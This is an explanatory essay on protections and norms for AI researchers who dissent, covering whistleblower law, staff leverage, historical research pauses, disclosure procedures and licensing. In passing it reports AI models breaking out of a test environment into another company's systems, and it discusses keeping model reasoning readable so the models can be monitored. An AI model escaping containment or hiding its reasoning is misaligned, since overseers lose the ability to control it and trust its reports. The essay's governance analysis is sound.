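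The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive protects people who report breaches of listed EU laws, and since August 2026 that has included breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff. If an employer dismisses a whistleblower, it has to show that it did so for a reason other than her report.

The EU directive still protects only employees who suspect a breach, but the AI Act widens what counts as one. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", so an employee who thinks her company has ignored a serious danger can usually argue that it has broken this duty. The directive's main limit for AI is geographical, because most frontier researchers work in California or London. Someone in San Francisco can send a report to the EU's AI Office, but she may have no European court to turn to if her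 employer dismisses her.

Britain, where Liguori worked, protects workers who report a likely danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law is being broken. It also voids any contract term that would stop them from reporting it. A DeepMind researcher could therefore probably ignore the non-disparagement clause to warn a regulator about a dangerous model. A general complaint that the company is reckless might not be protected.

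The table applies the American and European rules to some invented cases. Except in the last row, the person reports to a government authority.

| Report | SB 53 | US federal proposals | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester warns that a model could help someone kill hundreds of people | Protected | Protected | Protected if the developer also seems to have broken the AI Act |
| A pretraining researcher gives the same warning | Probably not | Protected | As above |
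| A contractor gives the same warning | No | Protected under the defence-bill amendment | As above |
| A safety tester warns of a danger to ten people | Only if the developer also seems to have broken SB 53 | Protected if the danger is substantial and specific | As above |
| A safety tester posts the warning on X | No | Probably not | Only in limited cases, such as an imminent danger |

### Scarce talent as a substitute for tenure

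A few researchers can speak freely because their employers badly need them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after people, and policies that let them criticise rivals and debate AI's dangers on X. California strengthens their bargaining power by refusing to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has bound some staff to such agreements for up to a year, according to a 2025 Business Insider report.

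Some researchers also have money of their own. An employee who has sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose the job, which gives her something like Robert Boyle's independence. A new recruit whose shares have not vested doesn't have that independence unless she is as willing as Coxon to give them up.

Employees have had real influence, though it is hard to separate from other pressures. Curi reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped persuade OpenAI to stop resisting regulation, and the company has since backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI says its positions depend mainly on what it sees in its own technology. Public anger about AI and a run of safety incidents had also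 given executives reasons to change course.

Other attempts failed. More than 600 Google employees petitioned the company's chief executive against a partnership with the Pentagon, but in April 2026 Google signed a deal that let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful government purpose. More than a thousand staff at the leading companies signed the Pacing the Frontier statement, a call to slow down, but a signature hurts an employer much less than a resignation does.

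In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. About 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. This was the biggest display of staff power at an AI company, and it did not favour caution. Bargaining power helps staff get what most of them want, so it does not give a lone dissenter the protection that tenure was meant to give a professor whom everyone else wanted gone.

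It also protects people according to how much the company would lose without them. Suppose a researcher's departure would cost her employer $20 million in delays, while her public criticism costs it $5 million in lost business. The company does better to keep her. If thousands of others could do her job, or AI systems could do nine-tenths of it, losing her might cost only $2 million, and the company would do better to dismiss her. She would be safe again if three equally valuable colleagues were ready to leave with her, because dismissing her would then cost $8 million. This is one reason public support from colleagues, like the support Coxon received, matters so much to people who stay.

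Safety researchers may have less power to dissent than the people who make models more capable, because a company can often release a model without them. Being well known in their field did not protect the three people OpenAI dismissed in October.

Coxon accused the companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. If they succeed, the researchers who built it will lose most of their bargaining power just when their objections matter most. Fewer people will know what the companies are doing, so fewer will be able to warn anyone. Researchers who want a fair hearing before dismissal, or the right to talk to evaluators, would do well to get these protections into contracts and laws while their employers still need them.

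Some staff at DeepMind's London office are trying to protect dissent through a union. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reported on 1 December that a coming vote would decide whether the union could negotiate for 1,200 employees. The organisers want staff to be able to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that lets armed forces automate killing. A union could also negotiate written charges and an independent appeal for anyone facing dismissal, including junior staff as well as well-known researchers. If AI did the research, though, a strike would lose most of its force, whereas a law would still bind the company.

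## When have scientists withheld or halted their own research, and could AI researchers do the same?

Scientists have rarely withheld or halted research because they thought it dangerous. Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* reviewed about 20 candidate episodes and shortlisted only six that resembled AI development. The two most successful were physicists' secrecy about nuclear fission in 1940 and biologists' pause on some genetic engineering in 1974. In both cases, people who controlled publication or research money helped enforce the restrictions. AI companies can do without journals and grants, so their researchers would need some other way to enforce a pause.

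### Fission secrecy in 1939 and 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard worried about nuclear explosives years before anyone knew how to make them. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he suggested in 1935 that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his idea for a chain reaction was unworkable and found secrecy alien to science. Szilard had also patented the idea, which made them suspect that he wanted money.

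Leo Szilard learned of fission in New York in January 1939. If a splitting uranium nucleus released enough neutrons to split others, a chain reaction was possible. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep such work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later send a cable asking for secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, describing his own fission research without mentioning secrecy. No cable came for weeks, and in March Joliot's team published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

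By then German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to go along with the majority and hold back Columbia's papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, so that the submission date secured their priority, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers, and the organisers brought in John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*.

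Joliot's team refused to join the pact. As far as the team knew, two refugees on the fringes of Columbia had thought it up, and the team found it hard to believe that every laboratory would keep it. They also needed to publish first to win money for research on nuclear power. A press report had wrongly suggested that Americans had announced the same discovery. On 22 April *Nature* printed the team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Columbia let its own papers go to print.

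Szilard tried again in 1940 with smaller requests. He held back his own paper on reactors and persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and was therefore suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist overseeing the group, asked him to keep the measurement secret.

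In June *Physical Review* printed a paper in which Berkeley physicists described the first step towards making plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, and physicists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his place on a National Academy of Sciences committee to write to journal editors and offer to have colleagues review every fission paper before publication. The reviewers would let harmless papers through and circulate sensitive ones to a limited group. Breit expected the sensitive papers to be published later with their original dates. Within weeks his committee controlled what American physicists could publish about fission.

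The government took no part in this. An admiral had told the physicists that April that they could censor themselves. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian tells Grace that control then passed from the journals to civilian officials and, by 1943, to the army. The physicists had expected secrecy to be temporary. Tate printed many of the withheld papers in April 1946, including two on the discovery of plutonium, after asking colleagues whether this was wise (APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024)). But that August Congress made whole categories of nuclear information secret by default. Aidinoff and Kaiser argue in *We've Been Here Before* that officials later used this system to silence critics.

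It is hard to say how much the physicists' silence achieved. Weart's best evidence that it had an effect is the carbon measurement. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study of Szilard, concludes that he probably slowed the German project, but that this may not have mattered much because the Germans were far behind for other reasons. The silence also gave information to Soviet physicists, who noticed that papers on fission had become scarce in *Physical Review* and, according to Aidinoff and Kaiser, took this as confirmation of their suspicions.

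### The recombinant DNA letter and Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus can make cells cancerous, and microbiologists who heard about the plan urged him to stop, which he did early in 1972. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, describes a similar worry at a government institute, where Andrew Lewis had made hybrid viruses. Once he published, scientific courtesy required him to send samples to anyone who asked. He thought the hybrids were hazardous and wanted to send them only to laboratories that could contain them, and his superiors agreed.

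By the summer of 1973 biologists had moved working genes for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. A majority at a conference that year voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Their letter, which NIH (2022) reproduces, admitted that nobody had established a hazard but said that prudence required a serious look. The Academy turned to Berg, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

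- Giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where such strains did not already have it.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria.

Berg and colleagues asked researchers to weigh experiments with other animal DNA carefully, but did not ask them to stop. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such work, to study the hazards and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg was later uneasy about the word "moratorium", because the letter had not treated every experiment as dangerous (DNA Learning Center's *The moratorium letter regarding risky experiments, Paul Berg*).

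Everyone complied even though no law required it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. One reason may be that a biologist could earn credit for a forbidden experiment only by publishing it, which would have exposed her.

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. Most of the scientists agreed to resume the work under strict rules. James Watson, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had signed the 1974 letter, but Loke reports that all three voted against the recommendations.

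NIH issued guidelines based on them in the summer of 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on the way out, and three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. NIH funded most of the research and could withdraw money from anyone who ignored the rules, but it had no such power over companies. Within a few years researchers had found the dangers to be minimal, and NIH relaxed the rules.

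### Did Asilomar keep regulators away?

Loke writes that a large motive for the conference was to avoid regulation by outsiders. One of the four non-scientists at the conference later recalled that their job was to warn the scientists how severely society would react if a dangerous organism escaped (Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015)). The organisers also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda, which kept the discussion to matters on which biologists were the experts.

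Some biologists then fought the laws politicians proposed. Norton Zinder, who had signed the 1974 letter, lobbied against a restrictive bill in New York, and the governor vetoed it in 1977. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission like the one for atomic energy. His bill died in a House committee, partly because two of the committee's leading members disliked each other, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. Radical scientists also suspected a commercial motive, and Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* pointed out that Stanford and the University of California had applied for patents.

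But the scientists asked a government agency, NIH, to write the rules, so they were probably not simply trying to keep the government out. Peterson finds that by 1973 many scientists in the field had accepted that the public would trust the research only if the government explicitly regulated it. They seem to have wanted a regulator they already knew. NIH suited them because it understood the science and wanted the research to succeed, which is also why critics thought it too friendly.

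Local politicians were less friendly. On the evening that federal officials announced the NIH guidelines, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on experiments at Harvard and MIT. A board that included doctors and other residents met twice a week through the autumn, while the experiments faced the threat of a complete ban. In February 1977 the city passed its own law, which added a local biohazards committee and regular inspections to the federal rules. Cambridge later became a centre of the biotechnology industry.

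Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough to earn public trust. The Cambridge case is good evidence for their conclusion and for the view that a field can survive outside rules. It is weaker evidence about safety, because the experiments turned out to be nearly harmless under either set of rules.

### Human embryos and He Jiankui

In March 2015 Berg, David Baltimore and 16 others wrote in *Science* that nobody should yet try to create a child from an edited embryo. CRISPR, the gene-editing tool, had made such editing much easier. A few weeks later a Chinese team published the first gene-editing experiments on human embryos, using ones that could not have developed into babies. That December the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create a child this way until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.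 In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies said that clinical trials might be acceptable one day under strict conditions.

Governments did most of the enforcing. NIH refused to fund embryo editing, and since late 2015 Congress has stopped the US drug regulator from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Chinese rules from 2003 forbade such pregnancies but carried no criminal penalty.

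He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators later found that he had raised his own money, avoided supervision and used a forged ethical approval. Several American scientists had known of his plans. Some advised him against going ahead, but none made the plans public in time to stop him.

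He presented the work at a summit in Hong Kong a few days later, and it was almost universally condemned. His university dismissed him, and no journal published his paper. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. Disapproval had not stopped him from breaking the pact, because he expected to become famous and needed only a small team and a fertility clinic.

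In March 2019 Berg joined 17 other scientists in asking governments to commit to a fixed-length moratorium. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021. Privately funded companies may test these limits next, since they don't need NIH grants and can look for countries with looser laws. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American start-up, had raised about $30 million for research on embryo editing.

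### Five conditions for restraint, tested on AI

Loke found five conditions that made restraint more likely: a visible risk, governments that seemed ready to step in, a small field, support from respected scientists, and support from gatekeepers such as journals. Loke warns that six cases, mostly from biology, are limited evidence. The table also applies these conditions to embryo editing and AI.

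| Condition | Fission, 1940 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Embryo editing, 2018 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible risk | Yes, once war began | Yes, though hypothetical | Yes | Yes |
| Threat of regulation | Little | Yes | Many countries already had rules | Some, but little that would stop research |
| Small field | Yes | Yes | No | Few leading companies, in rival countries |
| Gatekeepers | Journal editors | NIH and journals | Funders and journals, which He could do without | Chip makers and governments, if they chose to act |
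| Respected leaders | Breit and, reluctantly, Fermi | Berg and Baltimore | Many | Many, some of whom run the companies |

AI now meets the first condition fairly well. OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems, and senior safety researchers say publicly that AI could kill everyone. But the danger is less obvious than it was to Fermi's colleagues, who gave up publishing as Hitler's armies advanced, because most people who use AI see a helpful product.

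Biologists in 1975 had reason to fear that politicians would write cruder rules if scientists did nothing. AI companies face a weaker threat of regulation. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require them to assess and report risks, but not to abandon a line of research. AI companies will feel similar pressure only if they expect a law that would be worse for them than restraint.

A pact is more likely to hold in a small field because each extra member is another chance for it to fail. If each laboratory has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, a pact among five laboratories has a 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, chance of holding, while a pact among 20 has only a 36 per cent chance. Loke suggests that the relevant group in AI may be just the organisations trying to build the most general systems. There are few of these, but they include Chinese companies, which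 an agreement among American companies would not bind.

Journals can't act as gatekeepers for companies that make money from unpublished work, but suppliers of computing power might. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Governments have found physical things much easier to control than knowledge, so Vermeer thinks an international system like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous and needs large, visible resources. Such a system could limit the biggest training runs, because they need enormous numbers of chips, but it could not enforce a ban on a new training idea, which may be short enough to send in an email.

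Many respected leaders in AI are worried. Berg, however, could cancel his own experiments without asking an employer. If a scientist at a frontier lab refuses to run an experiment, her manager can give it to someone else. The chief executive can stop the experiment, but risks losing customers and investors to a competitor.

This suggests a sixth condition, that researchers must lose little by stopping and not benefit from cheating. The biologists of 1974 postponed some papers for a few months, and their rivals did the same. Joliot's team, which hoped to build a nuclear power industry, had more to lose and refused. An AI company would lose far more than either, and it could profit from a forbidden experiment for years without publishing anything. A pact between AI companies would therefore need inspectors or some technical means of checking compliance, which the biologists managed without.

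The Asilomar rules would also be a poor guide once a model is on sale. They equated safety with containment, and *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* points out that this approach may not work for organisms that people intend to release. Companies likewise build most AI models to release them.

### GPT-2 and the norms that followed

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could turn two sentences about unicorns in the Andes into a coherent nine-paragraph news story. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It therefore released only a small version, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and withheld the larger models, the training code and key parts of the data. In May it released a version three times as large and offered bigger ones, with up to 1.5 billion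 parameters, to selected partners working on defences.

Many researchers were annoyed, because their field had made a point of sharing its work. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) reports that some accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention and suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". But others followed OpenAI's example. The makers of GROVER, a similar model, held back their largest version, partly because of OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, a self-described curious hacker, reproduced the full GPT-2 on his own and then decided not to release it, to help establish a norm.

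OpenAI released the full model in November 2019 and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and the critics were probably right that the danger was small. But the delay did little harm, and it let researchers practise restraint when a mistake would have had minor consequences. Leahy, an outsider, had rebuilt the model within months, which also showed how short-lived such secrecy can be.

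Crootof proposed that researchers ask who might be hurt, how badly, how soon and how permanently, and what benefits the world would lose if they didn't publish. Researchers can always release a withheld model later, but they can't recall a published one. This favours caution, but Crootof warned that applying the principle of caution too strictly would stop useful research as well.

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and other groups, listed several ways to release risky work. Researchers can wait until defences are ready, release in stages, announce the release date in advance, wait until another group is about to publish something similar, or share the work only with people they trust. The organisation recognised that this is harder in AI than in computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in Microsoft's software can warn Microsoft first, but there is no company to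 warn about people's tendency to believe a realistic fake video.

It also raised the problem of researchers who lose credit because they kept a dangerous finding to themselves and had nowhere to register it. Szilard and Breit addressed this with dated manuscripts that journals would print later. An AI conference could offer the same service, though it would appeal more to academics than to companies, which care less about priority.

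### Navaie's disclosure ladder

These proposals mostly left the decision to whoever had done the research. Navaie sets out four levels of disclosure and a procedure for choosing between them.

| Level | What outsiders get |
|---|---|
| L0: public | Code, tests, overall results and, where the law allows, data |
| L1: public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or details of attacks, and with a recorded reason |
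| L2: controlled access | Vetted outsiders see the sensitive material on agreed terms |
| L3: delayed release | The public learns at once that something is missing and why, and gets it when the risk has fallen or defences exist |

A committee would have to approve each restriction. It would normally include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside expert. The members would write down who could misuse the material and how, and how likely and serious that misuse would be. They would also record whether a milder restriction would be enough, which level of restriction they chose, and when they will reconsider it. They would sign a public log. Anyone could appeal to a second committee, and at least half of its members would have to be new.

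Named people would then be answerable for the secrecy, whereas nobody was in the case of GPT-2. But L3 doesn't require a company to show outsiders the evidence during the delay, so the company could rely on a safety claim for years before anyone checked it. A company that uses a claim to justify releasing a model should have to offer controlled access to the evidence at the same time.

Navaie also uses the same procedure for trade secrets and dangerous information, although the public has much less interest in protecting trade secrets. The committee's first question would often distinguish the two, because a company can explain how a terrorist might use a recipe for a pathogen but not how one might use a disappointing test score.

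### A test for protective secrecy

A company can cite safety when it wants to guard a product, which Crootof calls the pretext problem. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI wrote that it was withholding the model's size, hardware and training method because of both competition and safety, and readers could not tell which reason applied to which detail.

Four questions can help to tell the difference:

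1. Can the company name a harm that the missing details would make easier?
2. Have qualified outsiders with no stake in the product seen those details?
3. Has the company published everything harmless, including results that embarrass it?
4. Has it set a date or condition for reviewing the secrecy?

The table applies them to three real cases and one invented one.

| What someone withheld | Named harm? | Seen by outsiders? | Harmless parts published? | Review? |
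|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes, a German bomb | A limited group of physicists | Yes | Breit expected to publish later |
| The larger GPT-2 models, 2019 | Yes, fake news and spam | Selected partners | Mostly | Yes, in stages |
| GPT-4's size and training method, 2023 | Only in general terms | OpenAI said it planned to show some third parties | Test results, but little about how it built the model | No date |
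| A test in which a competitor's model proved safer | No | No | No | No |

If a company withholds research without naming a harm, the secrecy protects the product. If it names a harm but lets no independent person examine the work, outsiders should treat the safety reason as unproven. OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model meets this test better than its critics allowed, although the company gained publicity from it.

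Secrecy can protect both the public and a company's commercial interests. For example, publishing a training method might help competitors and also help criminals remove a model's safeguards. Nobody has to work out the company's motive in such a case, because controlled access addresses both concerns. Outside reviewers can check the safety claim, and a confidentiality agreement can protect the trade secrets.

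### Pacing the Frontier and the letter of 1974

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They argued that the world might need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

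The signers included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and stresses that it was not a call for an immediate pause.

The eleven biologists of 1974 also wanted a government agency to act, but they first stopped some of their own experiments. They said exactly which ones and what would have to happen before the work resumed, so a colleague could have caught them breaking their word. The AI researchers named no experiment and promised nothing about their own work, so a signer could go on automating AI research without breaking any commitment.

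The AI researchers were sensible to ask for tools for verifying a pause before the pause itself, and they had better reasons to do so than the biologists would have had. NIH already existed in 1974 and could take over the problem within two years, but no organisation can yet check whether AI companies in several countries are keeping to a pause. Without that assurance, one group's restraint can achieve nothing, as happened in Szilard's first attempt, when Columbia held back its papers and Paris published.

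Even without these tools, Amodei and the other executives could have offered more than they did. They could have promised to halt a specified kind of work if named competitors did the same. They would have given up nothing until the others accepted, and the promise would have shown the government which tools to build first. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like labs to start designing such arrangements voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

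Mikita Balesni says that before OpenAI dismissed him, he was seeking an agreement on readable reasoning, which may be a closer match for the 1974 letter. Companies that joined would have to put off training methods that make a model's written reasoning unreadable, at least until someone finds another way to monitor the models. They could continue most of their other research, as most biologists did in 1974, and would give up much less than if they stopped training new models.

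## Should AI researchers need a credential or a licence?

AI researchers probably shouldn't need a licence to do or publish research. Several leading safety researchers never earned a doctorate, and outsiders sometimes find faults that insiders miss. Licensing makes more sense for the few people who approve a model for release, since their mistakes could do the most harm.

### What a licence adds to a reputation

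Physicists, unlike doctors, don't need a licence. Employers usually want a doctorate and references, but anyone may send a paper to a journal, and a physicist whom everyone distrusts can keep doing research if he pays for his own equipment. Doctors owe each patient a legal duty of care, patients can sue them for negligence, and a professional body can end their careers.

In one theory, society gives a profession power and some freedom to govern itself, and in return the profession agrees to serve the public. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai rely on this theory in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021). Economists have been more suspicious. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that American doctors used licensing to keep competitors out and fees high. Both accounts could be true of the same profession.

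Many engineers work without a licence. To get one in the United States, an engineer typically needs an accredited degree, four years' experience, two examinations and recommendations from licensed engineers, according to *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* in Communications of the ACM. But nearly all states exempt engineers who work for a company. On a large project, the person who approves the designs for submission to the state may be the only one who needs a licence. In 2001 about 40 per cent of civil engineers had one, compared with 10 per cent of electrical engineers.

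### How Andrew Wakefield lost his licence

In February 1998 the British gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet* about twelve children. It raised the possibility that the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella was linked to autism. Over the next six years the share of English toddlers who had the vaccine fell from about 92 to 80 per cent.

A journalist reported in 2004 that Wakefield had received money through lawyers who were preparing to sue the vaccine's makers. The General Medical Council, which keeps Britain's register of doctors, brought charges against him and two co-authors that October. Its panel began hearing the case in July 2007. The council's *Fitness to Practise Panel Hearing* (2010) lists three doctors and two laypeople as panel members, with a lawyer to advise them.

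In January 2010 the panel found that Wakefield had put children through invasive tests without proper ethical approval, had concealed his financial interests, and had paid children for blood samples at his son's birthday party. In May it struck him off the medical register, calling this "the only sanction that is appropriate to protect patients" (Kmietowicz, 2010, *Wakefield is struck off for the “serious and wide-ranging findings against him”*).

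The panel also struck off one of the co-authors, John Walker-Smith. He appealed, and the High Court judge Mitting overturned the decision in *Walker-Smith v General Medical Council* (2012). According to the Law Gazette, the panel had never settled whether Walker-Smith believed he was treating the children or experimenting on them, and his guilt depended largely on the answer.

The panel did not have to decide whether the vaccine causes autism, because epidemiologists had already tested that. The most impressive test was a 2002 study of more than 537,000 Danish children, which found no more autism among vaccinated children than among unvaccinated ones. But the licensing body could demand medical records and question the doctors, which other scientists had not managed to do. The General Medical Council's *Press Cuttings Summary* (2010) records that *The Lancet* retracted the paper only after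 the panel had published its findings.

The process was also very slow, taking twelve years from the paper to the sanction. After losing his licence, Wakefield continued to campaign against the vaccine from the United States, where he directed a film about it in 2016. A similar licensing body for AI could stop a dishonest researcher from approving models, but other researchers would still have to refute her claims.

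### The argument for following medicine

Strümke and colleagues start with a developer who discovers that her company's hiring software discriminates against minorities. Fixing it would make the product perform worse. She tells her managers, who ignore her and threaten to replace her. Everyone would be better off if all developers refused such work, but a developer who refuses alone loses her job and changes nothing.

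One proposal is to make AI development a single profession, with a compulsory licence for anyone who builds medium- or high-risk systems. National societies would keep registers of developers and write the profession's code of conduct, and a developer who broke the code could lose her licence. A manager would then gain little by replacing a developer who refused to break it, because the replacement would be bound by the same code.

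A licence could make a large difference even among developers who already have fairly strong scruples. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 30 developers could do the job, the company needs only one of them, and each would refuse with a probability of 90 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that all 30 refuse is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent. If fear of losing a licence raised each developer's probability of refusing to 99 per cent, that chance would be 0.99³⁰, or about 74 per cent. However, the company could still move the work to a country without licences or give it to an AI system.

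The scheme also needs a code that clearly forbids the task. Most developers might agree about the hiring software, but they would not agree about whether to build more capable models at all, since even Evan Hubinger, who thinks AI could kill everyone, works at Anthropic. Strümke and colleagues concede that professional codes might have less effect than they expect, and warn that large companies could gain influence over the organisations that write the codes.

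Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, was more concerned about the lack of informal sanctions. In Stanford HAI's interview *Rob Reich* (2022), he compared AI science to a "late-stage teenager" with great powers but undeveloped judgement. Biologists shunned He Jiankui after he edited human embryos, but Reich thought almost nobody could name an AI scientist whose colleagues had shunned him over a model. He thought a researcher would face no professional consequences for building, for example, a system that predicts from a person's face whether they will commit a crime.

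In 2020, a team at Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal. More than 2,000 researchers and others signed a letter asking the publisher Springer Nature not to publish the paper. The publisher said it had already rejected it, and the university withdrew its announcement. AI researchers can therefore punish one of their own when the work is public and plainly bad, but they have much less chance of doing so when a company never publishes the work.

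Reich wanted prominent AI scientists to speak up for a professional code, and he wanted outside bodies to audit companies. He also described a Stanford scheme that required applicants for certain grants to pass an ethics review before they got the money. This lets the reviewers block funding, but it gives them no power over researchers who don't need a grant.

### What AI lacks

The best-known objection to copying medicine is Mittelstadt's *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 groups had published ethical principles for AI, many of which resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that the principles work in medicine because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

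Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and the law obliges them to serve it, whereas AI developers have no patients and their companies' main legal duty is to shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of scandals and reforms that have taught doctors what counts as bad practice. It has tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and detailed guidance, and courts and medical boards can punish doctors who violate its standards. By contrast, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society for computing, can only expel members, who can still work in the field afterwards.

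It is also harder to assign blame when an AI system causes harm. A large team builds the system, and there may be no member who understands all of it. The people who made a harmful decision may never hear of the harm, whereas a surgeon usually learns quickly if an operation has gone wrong.

The first objection is weaker for AI safety researchers than for AI developers in general, because nearly all safety researchers want to prevent serious harm. But they lack the other three advantages. They have no agreed way of showing that a model is safe, so a disciplinary panel would struggle to tell negligence from an honest difference of opinion. Walker-Smith's case was hard even though the panel could rely on established rules for medical research.

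Mittelstadt suggested licensing developers of high-risk systems first, such as those who build facial recognition for the police. But he warned that professional codes direct attention to unethical individuals and away from the organisations that employ them.

### Do codes of ethics change what programmers do?

The ACM has had a code of ethics since 1972. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affects decisions. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company had strong ethical standards. The rest read that its culture was based on the ACM's code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then made decisions in 11 difficult situations, most of which came from questions programmers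 had posted online or from an earlier study of business ethics.

The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made diesel cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write software to evade a test, as were 21 of the 56 who had not seen it.

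Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it would write the software, but 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that real cases may teach ethics better than a code. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and those who follow such news may already have been more careful.

The experiment could have missed a modest effect, because with about 50 professionals in each group even a difference of ten percentage points would probably not have been statistically significant. It also compared the code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics, and nobody in the imaginary company faced a penalty for ignoring the code. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work, which found that merely having a code made no detectable difference,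 but that codes had an effect when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

*Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that codes fail for a more basic reason: they cannot guide an engineer who is unsure what to do. An instruction to "avoid harm" does little to help someone decide whether to release a model that refuses 94 per cent of dangerous requests.

Oaths have the same weakness. *Do scientists need an AI Hippocratic oath?* (D'Agostino, 2022) found scientists and technologists divided. One supporter thought an oath would make the community's expectations explicit, while a member of Google's health advisory board called the idea more of a "feel good" tactic. Most medical schools no longer require the original oath, so that oath can't be what makes doctors behave well.

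### Why software engineers remained unlicensed

Texas began licensing software engineers in 1998 and asked two professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, to help design an examination. The ACM's council voted against licensing in May 1999, calling it premature, and a year later the ACM left the joint committee working on the profession's standards. According to Communications of the ACM, the council's main reason was that the public would take a licence as an assurance that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought nobody knew enough to give that assurance.

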